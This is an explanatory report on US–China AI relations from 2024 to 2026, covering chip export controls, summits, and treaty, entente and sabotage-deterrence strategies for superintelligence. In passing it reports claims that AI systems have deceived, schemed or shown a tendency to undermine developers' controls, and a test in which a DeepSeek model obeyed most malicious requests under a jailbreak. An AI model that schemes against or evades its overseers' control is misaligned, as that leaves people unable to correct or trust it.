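# US–China relations on AI from 2024 to 2026, and what they show about treaty, entente and mutual-deterrence strategies

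## The two countries, the technology and the question

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and both governments see the technology as valuable and dangerous. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since May 2024, officials from both countries have also met infrequently to discuss AI's risks. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, along with a tariff framework and a longer trade truce.

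A dispute about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, underlies these dealings. Three published strategies for its arrival rest on different beliefs about China: that it will join a treaty, that a coalition of democracies can stay ahead of it, or that each side will deter the other by threatening sabotage. The record since 2024 gives some evidence about which belief is closest to the truth. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". An American statement about "super intelligence" may therefore concern AI of any kind, while the three strategies use the word in its older, narrower sense.

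### Why chips matter, and who makes them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by passing huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting those numbers slightly after each batch. Almost all of this work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications in a step can run at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first designed for video games, does thousands of small calculations at once, so it suits the job far better than an ordinary processor.

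A chip that calculates quickly wastes its speed if it has to wait for data, so the best AI chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough. Training is also spread across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so the links between them matter too. The computing power a developer can assemble, usually called compute, roughly limits what model it can train with a given method and how many users it can then serve. Developers can raise these limits by using better methods or by buying more chips of a less capable kind, though the second option takes more electricity and engineering.

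Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that developers use for this work, but it owns no factory to make them. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. South Korean firms supply most of the HBM, and American firms such as Cadence sell the software that engineers use to lay out chips. No country contains the whole supply chain, but American technology is used at so many points in it that the US government claims authority over chips that never enter the United States. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, a foreign factory that uses American tools may need an American licence to sell what it makes.

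China is weakest in the parts of the chip supply chain that have the fewest suppliers. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, reported in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and that some experts regard high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a chokepoint for the Ascend chips of Huawei, China's main rival to Nvidia. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy while they tried to build their own, and judged them "probably many years behind", in remarks quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent was defending his government's policy, and he gave no measure of the gap.

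China also has strengths. In 2014 Beijing set a goal of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, and it has spent public money on this ever since. China restricts exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, which foreign manufacturers need, and these restrictions have already changed American policy. In July 2025 the US government dropped a new licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms. Antitrust reviews give China a less visible source of leverage, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a 2020 review, Chinese officials required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, which may help those customers stockpile ahead of new restrictions. Chinese developers have also done well with less powerful hardware. DeepSeek, the best known of them,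 used a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules.

### The export controls of 2022 and 2023

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system. It can control a product, or control a buyer by adding it to the Entity List, as the first Trump administration did with Huawei. Until 2022, US chip policy towards China relied mostly on listing buyers. A listed company could get round this by spinning off a unit that was not on the list, and Huawei's sale of its phone business Honor in 2020 had that effect.

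The rules of 7 October 2022 covered China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release that announced them, set out restrictions on advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers, and equipment China might use to make such chips itself. Licence applications to supply equipment to Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial" if the factories made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, memory chips (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory of 128 layers or more. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. The stated reasons were weapons, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, and did not include superintelligence.

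The 2022 chip rules combined a limit on calculating speed with a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia kept the calculating speed, cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that these could train models nearly as well as the originals. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test and rewrote the rest. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) summarises the changes, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed them in detail.

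The main measure since then is total processing performance (TPP). To find it, take the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiply by the bit length of the operation, and keep the highest result across all bit lengths. Nvidia's A100, a chip of 2020, does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

A data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, which the A100 just exceeds, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres, and is a proxy for how advanced the chip is. It was meant to stop Chinese buyers from assembling large numbers of smaller but equally modern chips. Exporters of chips in a band below these thresholds need only notify BIS in advance, and BIS then has 25 days to decide whether to require a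 licence.

Within weeks, Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip that fell below both thresholds for the lower band. Those thresholds were a TPP of 2,400, or a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP above 1,600. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. It kept fast memory, which made it good at running models, though not at training them. Whether Nvidia could sell it in China became one of the main disputes of 2025.

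The 2023 rules also applied to Chinese companies abroad. Any firm headquartered in China now needed a licence to get controlled chips in any country, so a subsidiary in Germany could no longer buy chips that its parent could not. But a Chinese company could still remotely rent time on the same chips in a foreign data centre, as long as the data centre's owner was not Chinese. CSET pointed this out at the time and expected new rules within the year.

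### Who decides in each capital

The White House sets US policy, and Trump often does so himself, in person and at short notice. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks with China on AI. He and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the first round of the new dialogue in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They are an unusual choice, since neither works mainly on arms control or computer security. They led the dialogue because the two teams discussed AI during consultations on trade, as described in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published by China Daily.

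The Commerce Department's BIS writes and enforces the chip rules. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, and could pass a new law to tighten the controls or take decisions away from the president. Members of Congress have objected to Trump's bargaining over chips, and his party lost ground in the midterm elections of November 2026.

These bodies do not always act together. On 30 November 2026 the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative warned American firms of rising legal risks in China, including prosecution and bans on leaving the country. Treasury and Commerce did not sign the warning. A former official called their absence unusual in a Reuters report, which Mediafax carried in Romanian as *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*.

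The Communist Party leadership, headed by Xi, makes the large decisions in Beijing, and outsiders see much less of how it reaches them. The Foreign Ministry publishes China's account of meetings between leaders and speaks for the country on global rules for AI. The Commerce Ministry handles trade talks and licenses exports of critical minerals, so most Chinese retaliation against chip controls goes through it. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) noted that both ministries objected when Washington restricted remote access in November 2026. The Party owns *Global Times*, so its reports are good evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear.

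### A table of dates

Most of the entries below are rules or meetings, but two are promises: the November 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons and the line of communication for AI incidents. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a report on the Shenzhen summit from the Czech site Centrum.cz, mentions the pledge. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the line of communication.

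| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva |
| November 2024 | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and puts 140 more Chinese entities on the Entity List |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
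| April 2025 | The US government requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | BIS approves sales of the H20 to China, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree a trade truce in South Korea |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China |
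| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington; the two governments agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department issues a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### Three strategies and their premises

The treaty strategy would halt or limit the development of superintelligence through a verified agreement that includes the United States and China. Both governments would have to be willing to sign it, keep it and let others check their compliance.

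Under the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain and keep a lead in AI, deny rivals the means to catch up, and bargain from strength. This works only if the lead is large enough to matter and the coalition is steady enough to keep it.

The third strategy, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It is based on the claim that states will deter one another from seizing sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. This works only if each side can see what the other is building, can damage it, and believes the other would carry out its threat.

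Nobody can test a whole strategy for the arrival of superintelligence before superintelligence arrives. What events can bear on is a premise, a belief about the world that the strategy needs to be true if it is to work. An event counts for a premise when it was more likely to happen if the premise is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if the premise is true ÷ probability of the event if the premise is false)

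At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Such a statement, even from a president, is weak evidence that Beijing would accept inspected limits on AI, because a government would very likely say this whether or not it ever meant to admit inspectors. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Beijing would accept such limits. If the chance of Xi making the statement is 90% if Beijing would accept them and 80% if it would not (invented figures, but the order of magnitude seems fair), the statement should raise that person's estimate to about 53%. Actions that a government opposed to inspection would be unlikely to take can be much stronger evidence. For example, if the chance of China letting American inspectors into one large data centre were 20% if it would accept limits and 1% if it would not, seeing it happen should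 raise the same person's estimate from 50% to about 95%.

A premise can also be false in 2026 and become true later, for instance after an accident that frightens both governments. Some premises have not been tested. The United States has not offered China a treaty to halt superintelligence, and Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed "globalist" regulation of the technology, as WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reported. The fact that China has not signed such a treaty is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if offered one. Even if one premise holds, a strategy may still fail because another does not.

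The remote-access rule of November 2026 provides mixed evidence about the three strategies. Washington issued it three days before a summit that Trump badly wanted to go well, which supports the entente premise that the United States will accept some friction to keep its lead. But the gap it addressed had been public knowledge since October 2023, and three years is a long time in this industry, so the rule also counts against the premise that the United States acts quickly enough. Beijing objected to the rule, but the summit went ahead, and Xi used it to ask for closer coordination on AI safety. This helps the case for a treaty, since chip controls and safety talks can evidently continue together, at least at this level of pressure. The rule has almost no bearing on deterrence by sabotage, because it concerns who may rent chips.

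## The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that no country would gain by building superintelligence first, because nobody yet knows how to control it. Andrea Miotti, director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, made this argument in the Future of Life Institute's October 2024 interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said "the only winner is super intelligence" if nations race to build it.

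The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building superintelligence with current methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the AI race as a coordination problem in which no state wants AI that escapes human control, but each keeps developing it because AI brings benefits and none wants to fall behind.

Neither country can solve this by stopping alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The speaker in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*,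 also argued against racing, saying that a plan to beat China might leave American companies only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

How much interest the rivals share depends on how likely loss of control is. Suppose both have agreed to stop and one of them thinks about cheating. Let p be the chance that the cheat's superintelligence escapes control, V the value of having it under control, and D the damage if it escapes. Cheating pays if

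(1 − p) × V > p × D

The prize must be worth more than nine times the damage if p is 90%, but only more than a ninth of it if p is 10%. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even this should be enough to make governments stop, since the damage is the death of everyone. But a leader who imagines the damage as a bad accident could make the same calculation and decide to cheat. The argument therefore persuades only governments that already accept much of Scher and colleagues' view of the danger, and even those would want proof that the other side had stopped.

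### A Narrow Path

ControlAI's plan of October 2024, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Countries would first set up laws and regulators strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep rivalry from undoing those laws. After that, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and predict what a system can do, and engineers could build powerful AI that stays under human control. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the 20-year figure served partly to make his team ask whether each measure would last that long.

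The national laws would forbid AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the computers they run on, and AIs whose abilities the developer cannot bound in advance. A program that only predicts protein shapes would easily pass the last test, but today's general-purpose models would have trouble passing it. Regulators would also license developers and limit their compute. Because Miotti accepts that compute is only a proxy for intelligence, he also wants governments to compare AIs with human remote workers and treat any AI that does better as over the compute limit.

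ControlAI bases its international phase on the nuclear system. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would track the world's AI chips and check that countries enforced the rules. It would also enforce a cap on the total computing power of any one data centre. The cap is meant to lengthen breakout time, the arms-control term for how long a violator needs, after first breaking the rules, to get what the rules prohibit. Anyone who wanted to train a much larger model would have to smuggle in chips and then wait, for years by Miotti's account, which would give other governments time to decide what to do.

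Miotti's precedents include the ban on biological weapons. He concedes that states have sometimes broken it, but this understates how serious the violations were. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of two decades.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI's governance team published a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles in November 2025. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium above a compute limit, but MIRI's draft contains far more on inspection. Its training limits are measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after the main run.

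| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are low enough that training at the frontier would stop at once, though companies could go on running existing models. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, training DeepSeek-R1, the model that made its Chinese developer famous in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each.

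Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. *Article II* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion version of the draft, puts their combined total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules, at 253,440. About 51 of Nvidia's older A100s would match that. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a task together, so an owner could not escape the rule just by dividing them among several machines.

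Washington and Beijing would govern the system as the first, and perhaps only, members of an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consent. Before a run of more than 10²² operations, a developer would have to show its code and data to inspectors from a technical body under the council, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve. The inspectors could also pause the run partway through.

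Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, but according to MIRI the council would have to approve it. If that approval must also be unanimous, either government could block a visit to its own territory. But the draft also commits both countries to keep monitoring each other with their own intelligence services, which would help. A member could leave on twelve months' notice.

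Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the AI industry would lose money. China would have to let American inspectors into its largest data centres, which may be the harder concession. The draft also allows members, as a last resort, to launch cyber or military attacks on a site where someone is developing superintelligence, a provision close to the strategy of deterrence by sabotage.

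### Why inspectors would count chips

Anyone can copy a program without leaving a trace, but an AI chip is an expensive object that few firms can make and that uses a lot of electricity. The number of chips also sets how long a training run takes:

time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second at its peak. Sixteen of them, running at half that speed, would need about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. With 128 chips, costing about $4 million, a cheat could reach that limit in six months and could probably hide the chips in an ordinary office building. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same six months would take 12,800 chips, costing about $400 million and drawing about nine megawatts, not counting cooling. That is much harder to hide from chip sellers, power companies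 and foreign intelligence services. Counting chips should therefore catch a secret project at the frontier far more reliably than a small breach of the treaty's limit.

Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They reject voluntary declarations because each government would assume the other was hiding something. Inspectors would then track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to close.

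Finally, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first this would need constant physical access. The designers hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips can later replace some visits. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the links between chips, as the 2022 US export rules did.

A treaty is easier to verify while Nvidia designs and TSMC makes most advanced chips. China's drive to build its own supply chain, which American export controls encourage, makes verification harder. Each new Chinese factory would be another place to inspect, and Nvidia's sales records would not cover the chips made there.

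### Better algorithms and hidden clusters

The main technical objection to both designs is that they fix the amount of computing, while the same amount can do more each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s at half speed would need about 16 years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1. After three more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally able model in about seven months. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be enough to train dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers.

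They reply that the treaty should restrict research as well. Their draft would limit work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and training spread across distant sites. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors at approved training runs would look for unfamiliar methods as a sign of forbidden work.

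This is much weaker than counting chips, because a few people can have an important idea without buying anything. The paper cites an estimate that a single idea, the transformer, which is the design behind most language models, was worth around two years of ordinary progress. It concedes that such an advance could come with little warning.

Someone might also cheat by spreading a large training run over many small clusters. Miotti answers that chips work inefficiently when they exchange data over the internet, and that governments could punish anyone they caught. He gives no figures for the lost efficiency, so it is hard to judge how long his answer will remain valid.

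A government that openly abandoned the agreement could start a large training run quickly, because the MIRI draft allows chips to remain in existence. Scrapping the chips and the factories might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but the draft keeps them so that people can go on using present-day AI. According to the draft, the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but may not if they wait.

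### Scientists on both sides

Treaty advocates point to Chinese scientists as evidence that Beijing could be persuaded. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named two Chinese signatories: Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu.

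Yao and Zhang had already founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants called for "coordinated global action" against uncontrolled development, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reported. Meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London followed, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* includes the Shanghai signatories' warning that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls.

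Some of these people advise the Chinese government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, studied CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI institutions that represents the country abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's cabinet. Carnegie found the network's claim of official support credible but could not establish how close its relationship with the government was. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) adds Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

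These signs overlap a good deal. Yao helped found the dialogues, signed the statements from at least the first four, signed the 2025 statement and is a leading figure in CnAISDA, so an advocate who lists them separately is partly counting his support more than once. Still, a scientist of his standing would be less likely to call publicly for a prohibition if the Communist Party had ruled the idea out. His call doesn't show whether Xi shares the fear, and Beijing's own plans for global AI governance are better evidence of official policy.

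### What would have to be true

Four premises carry the case for a treaty.

1. **Both governments come to fear superintelligence itself.** Fear of the other side's AI, or of criminals who use AI, would not be enough, because a government can respond to those by building more. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

2. **They will negotiate about it despite their rivalry.** MIRI does not expect them to sign the whole draft at once. It suggests that they start with a joint promise not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure lines between officials and warn each other of large training runs, and only later bargain over limits. The incident channel of September 2026 looks like one of these early steps, though governments that never meant to limit AI could want such a channel too.

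3. **Each side can check that the other complies.** Chips make this plausible for large projects. It also depends on Beijing and Washington letting each other's inspectors in, and on some way of checking research.

4. **There is time.** The two governments would have to finish before anyone builds superintelligence, and before better algorithms or scattered chips make the rules impossible to check. ControlAI's estimate in October 2024 was that superintelligence might arrive in three to 15 years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty from which MIRI took several of its inspection rules.

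## The case for an entente of democracies

Supporters of an entente doubt that anyone could make China keep a treaty. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if every company in the democracies stopped building advanced AI, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He wants democracies to build "powerful AI" before China does, with enough of a lead to build it carefully. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which is close to superintelligence.

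### The plan of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China was still in the race. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected AI to take over AI research and produce superintelligence about a year after AI matched human ability. He warned that if China built it first, it might set up a stable totalitarian regime over the world. According to the online notes *AGI as National Security*, he proposed an alliance of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which joined the British and American atomic bomb projects, and nonproliferation rules like those for nuclear weapons.

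Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposes an "entente" of democracies, a term it credits to a then-forthcoming paper from the research institute RAND. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. AI would then give it military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits, such as new medicines and faster growth, for any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the rest would become isolated, until even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same offer. Amodei hoped the result would be an "eternal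 1991", with democracies permanently as strong as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

He also suggested that democracies could use AI to get information past autocrats' censorship. Beijing could reasonably read that as a plan to bring down the Communist Party, which makes it harder to persuade China to accept the final bargain.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, and that such a state may pose no threat to others. This is a fair objection to the military half of the argument, which assumes that China will be aggressive abroad, or at least that the risk is too large to accept. It is a weaker objection to the other half, because Amodei would want to prevent AI-enabled repression inside China even if China never attacked anyone.

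### What an advantage in chips is worth

After DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025, many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model R1 was built on came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that training costs were falling by a factor of about four each year anyway. Developers spend such savings on training better models, so he expected them to want as many chips as ever.

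Amodei estimated that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which cost around $1 billion. He argued that a buyer could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and concluded that well-enforced export controls would determine whether the world became "bipolar" or "unipolar". In a bipolar world, China also gets millions of chips and might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. In a unipolar world, only the United States and its allies have such AI, at least for a time, and they might make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI.

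A rough formula shows how chips turn into time. Suppose both countries have equally good methods and one has R times as much compute as the other. Suppose also that each country's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

lag in years = log R ÷ log g

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that advantage amounts to a lead of about 21 months. If it grows twelvefold, because developers also triple their stock of chips each year, the lead is about 12 months. The same advantage in chips therefore gives a shorter lead when AI progresses faster. This calculation leaves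 out theft and differences in talent, but the results are close to the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes the United States can secure by 2028.

By January 2026 Amodei wanted the United States to sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, though he now expected less from such controls. He thought they might slow China for a few years, but no longer, because China would eventually make its own chips. Democracies could "spend" that buffer on building AI more carefully. He also gave more attention to the danger that democracies would abuse AI themselves, and called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate.

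Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from controls that hold them back. Amodei says the goal is to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still benefit from AI in science and medicine. His interest in the outcome is a reason to check his account of the controls against other evidence, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Spending a lead

Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "every month of lead will matter for safety too." If two rivals are nearly level, each will worry that stopping to test a dangerous model would let the other win. A large lead reduces that pressure.

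Suppose the United States could build superintelligence 36 months from now, but making it safe would take six more months. The figures below are invented and count months from today.

| Case | US could build it | US builds it after the safety delay | China builds it | US lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-month lead | 36 | 42 | 40 | −2 |
| 12-month lead, because controls slow China | 36 | 42 | 48 | 6 |
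| 12-month lead, because the US speeds up | 28 | 34 | 40 | 6 |

If the safety work takes six months, a United States with a four-month lead would finish two months behind China by doing it, so its leaders would be strongly tempted to skip it. With a 12-month lead, they could do all of it and still finish six months ahead.

How the United States gets its lead also matters. If chip controls slow China down, nobody builds superintelligence before month 42. If the United States gets the same lead by scaling faster, superintelligence arrives in month 34, earlier than a reckless United States would have built it under the controls, and safety researchers have less time to prepare. The entente plan calls for both methods, but only denying chips to China clearly helps safety.

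A lead delays the danger from a careless rival but does not remove it. China's system still arrives six months after the American one, perhaps with no safety work behind it. In those six months, the coalition would have to share its safety methods, persuade China to stop, or force it to stop.

A country's lead is also different from a company's. An American developer might be a year ahead of China but only two months ahead of another American developer, so on its own it could take only two months for extra caution before losing its lead. Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies. In a June 2026 essay, he conceded that measures such as transparency laws and export controls "are not enough". He called for outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block dangerous ones, as *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes, and in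 September he urged the whole industry to pace itself. Without such rules, domestic competition could use up the time gained through chip controls.

Anthropic argues that American developers would also make better use of the time. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by a US government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern openness and misuse by customers, so they are only weak evidence about which country would keep control of a superintelligence.

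### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei within days in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. His main reason was that a race to build AI nobody can control has no winner, which is also the reason Miotti gives for a treaty. Tegmark thought developers were closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it.

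The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar case in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*. Learning to make AI do what its operators intend would normally take a lot of trial and error, but with superintelligence, the first serious error could leave no chance to try again. The Chernobyl disaster happened even though scientists understood the reactor's physics, and AI engineers have no comparable understanding of their systems.

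In the example above, the safety work took six months. If it takes ten years, chip controls can't provide a long enough lead. ControlAI's treaty plan would hold off superintelligence for 20 years, while Amodei thinks controls can delay China by a few years at most. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

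Amodei thinks there is a real risk that AI will turn on people, though he denies that it will do so by default. He says AI models have already deceived and schemed in ways their developers did not intend, but he rejects the claim that theory alone shows disaster is probable. He also says a general halt is unenforceable, so the choice is between a race with a buffer and one without.

Supporters of the entente have another reply, which works even if Tegmark is right about control. If the democracies were a year ahead and found control too hard, they could stop and offer Beijing a treaty, which they would hardly dare to do with a lead of only a month. This seems the better reply, but it depends on the democracies noticing the danger in time and being willing to stop when they have nearly won. Their attempt to get ahead might also have convinced Beijing by then that any American offer was a trick.

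### What governments took up

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 adopted more of the entente's methods. It called for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to allies and partners. It also proposed extending controls on chipmaking machines to their components, and pressing allies to match American rules by threatening to use tariffs and the foreign direct product rules if they refused.

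The Action Plan does not take up the main safety argument. It funds research into how AI models work, but does not suggest using an American lead to develop AI more slowly. It treats American AI as a product to sell and does not ask buyers to support democracy in return.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia signed its declaration alongside the United States. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the first summit without signing, and Taiwan took part as a guest. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Neither is a democracy, and Amodei had urged caution about putting very large data centres in such countries. The declaration is not binding and sets no common export controls. Four days before the launch, Trump announced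 he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

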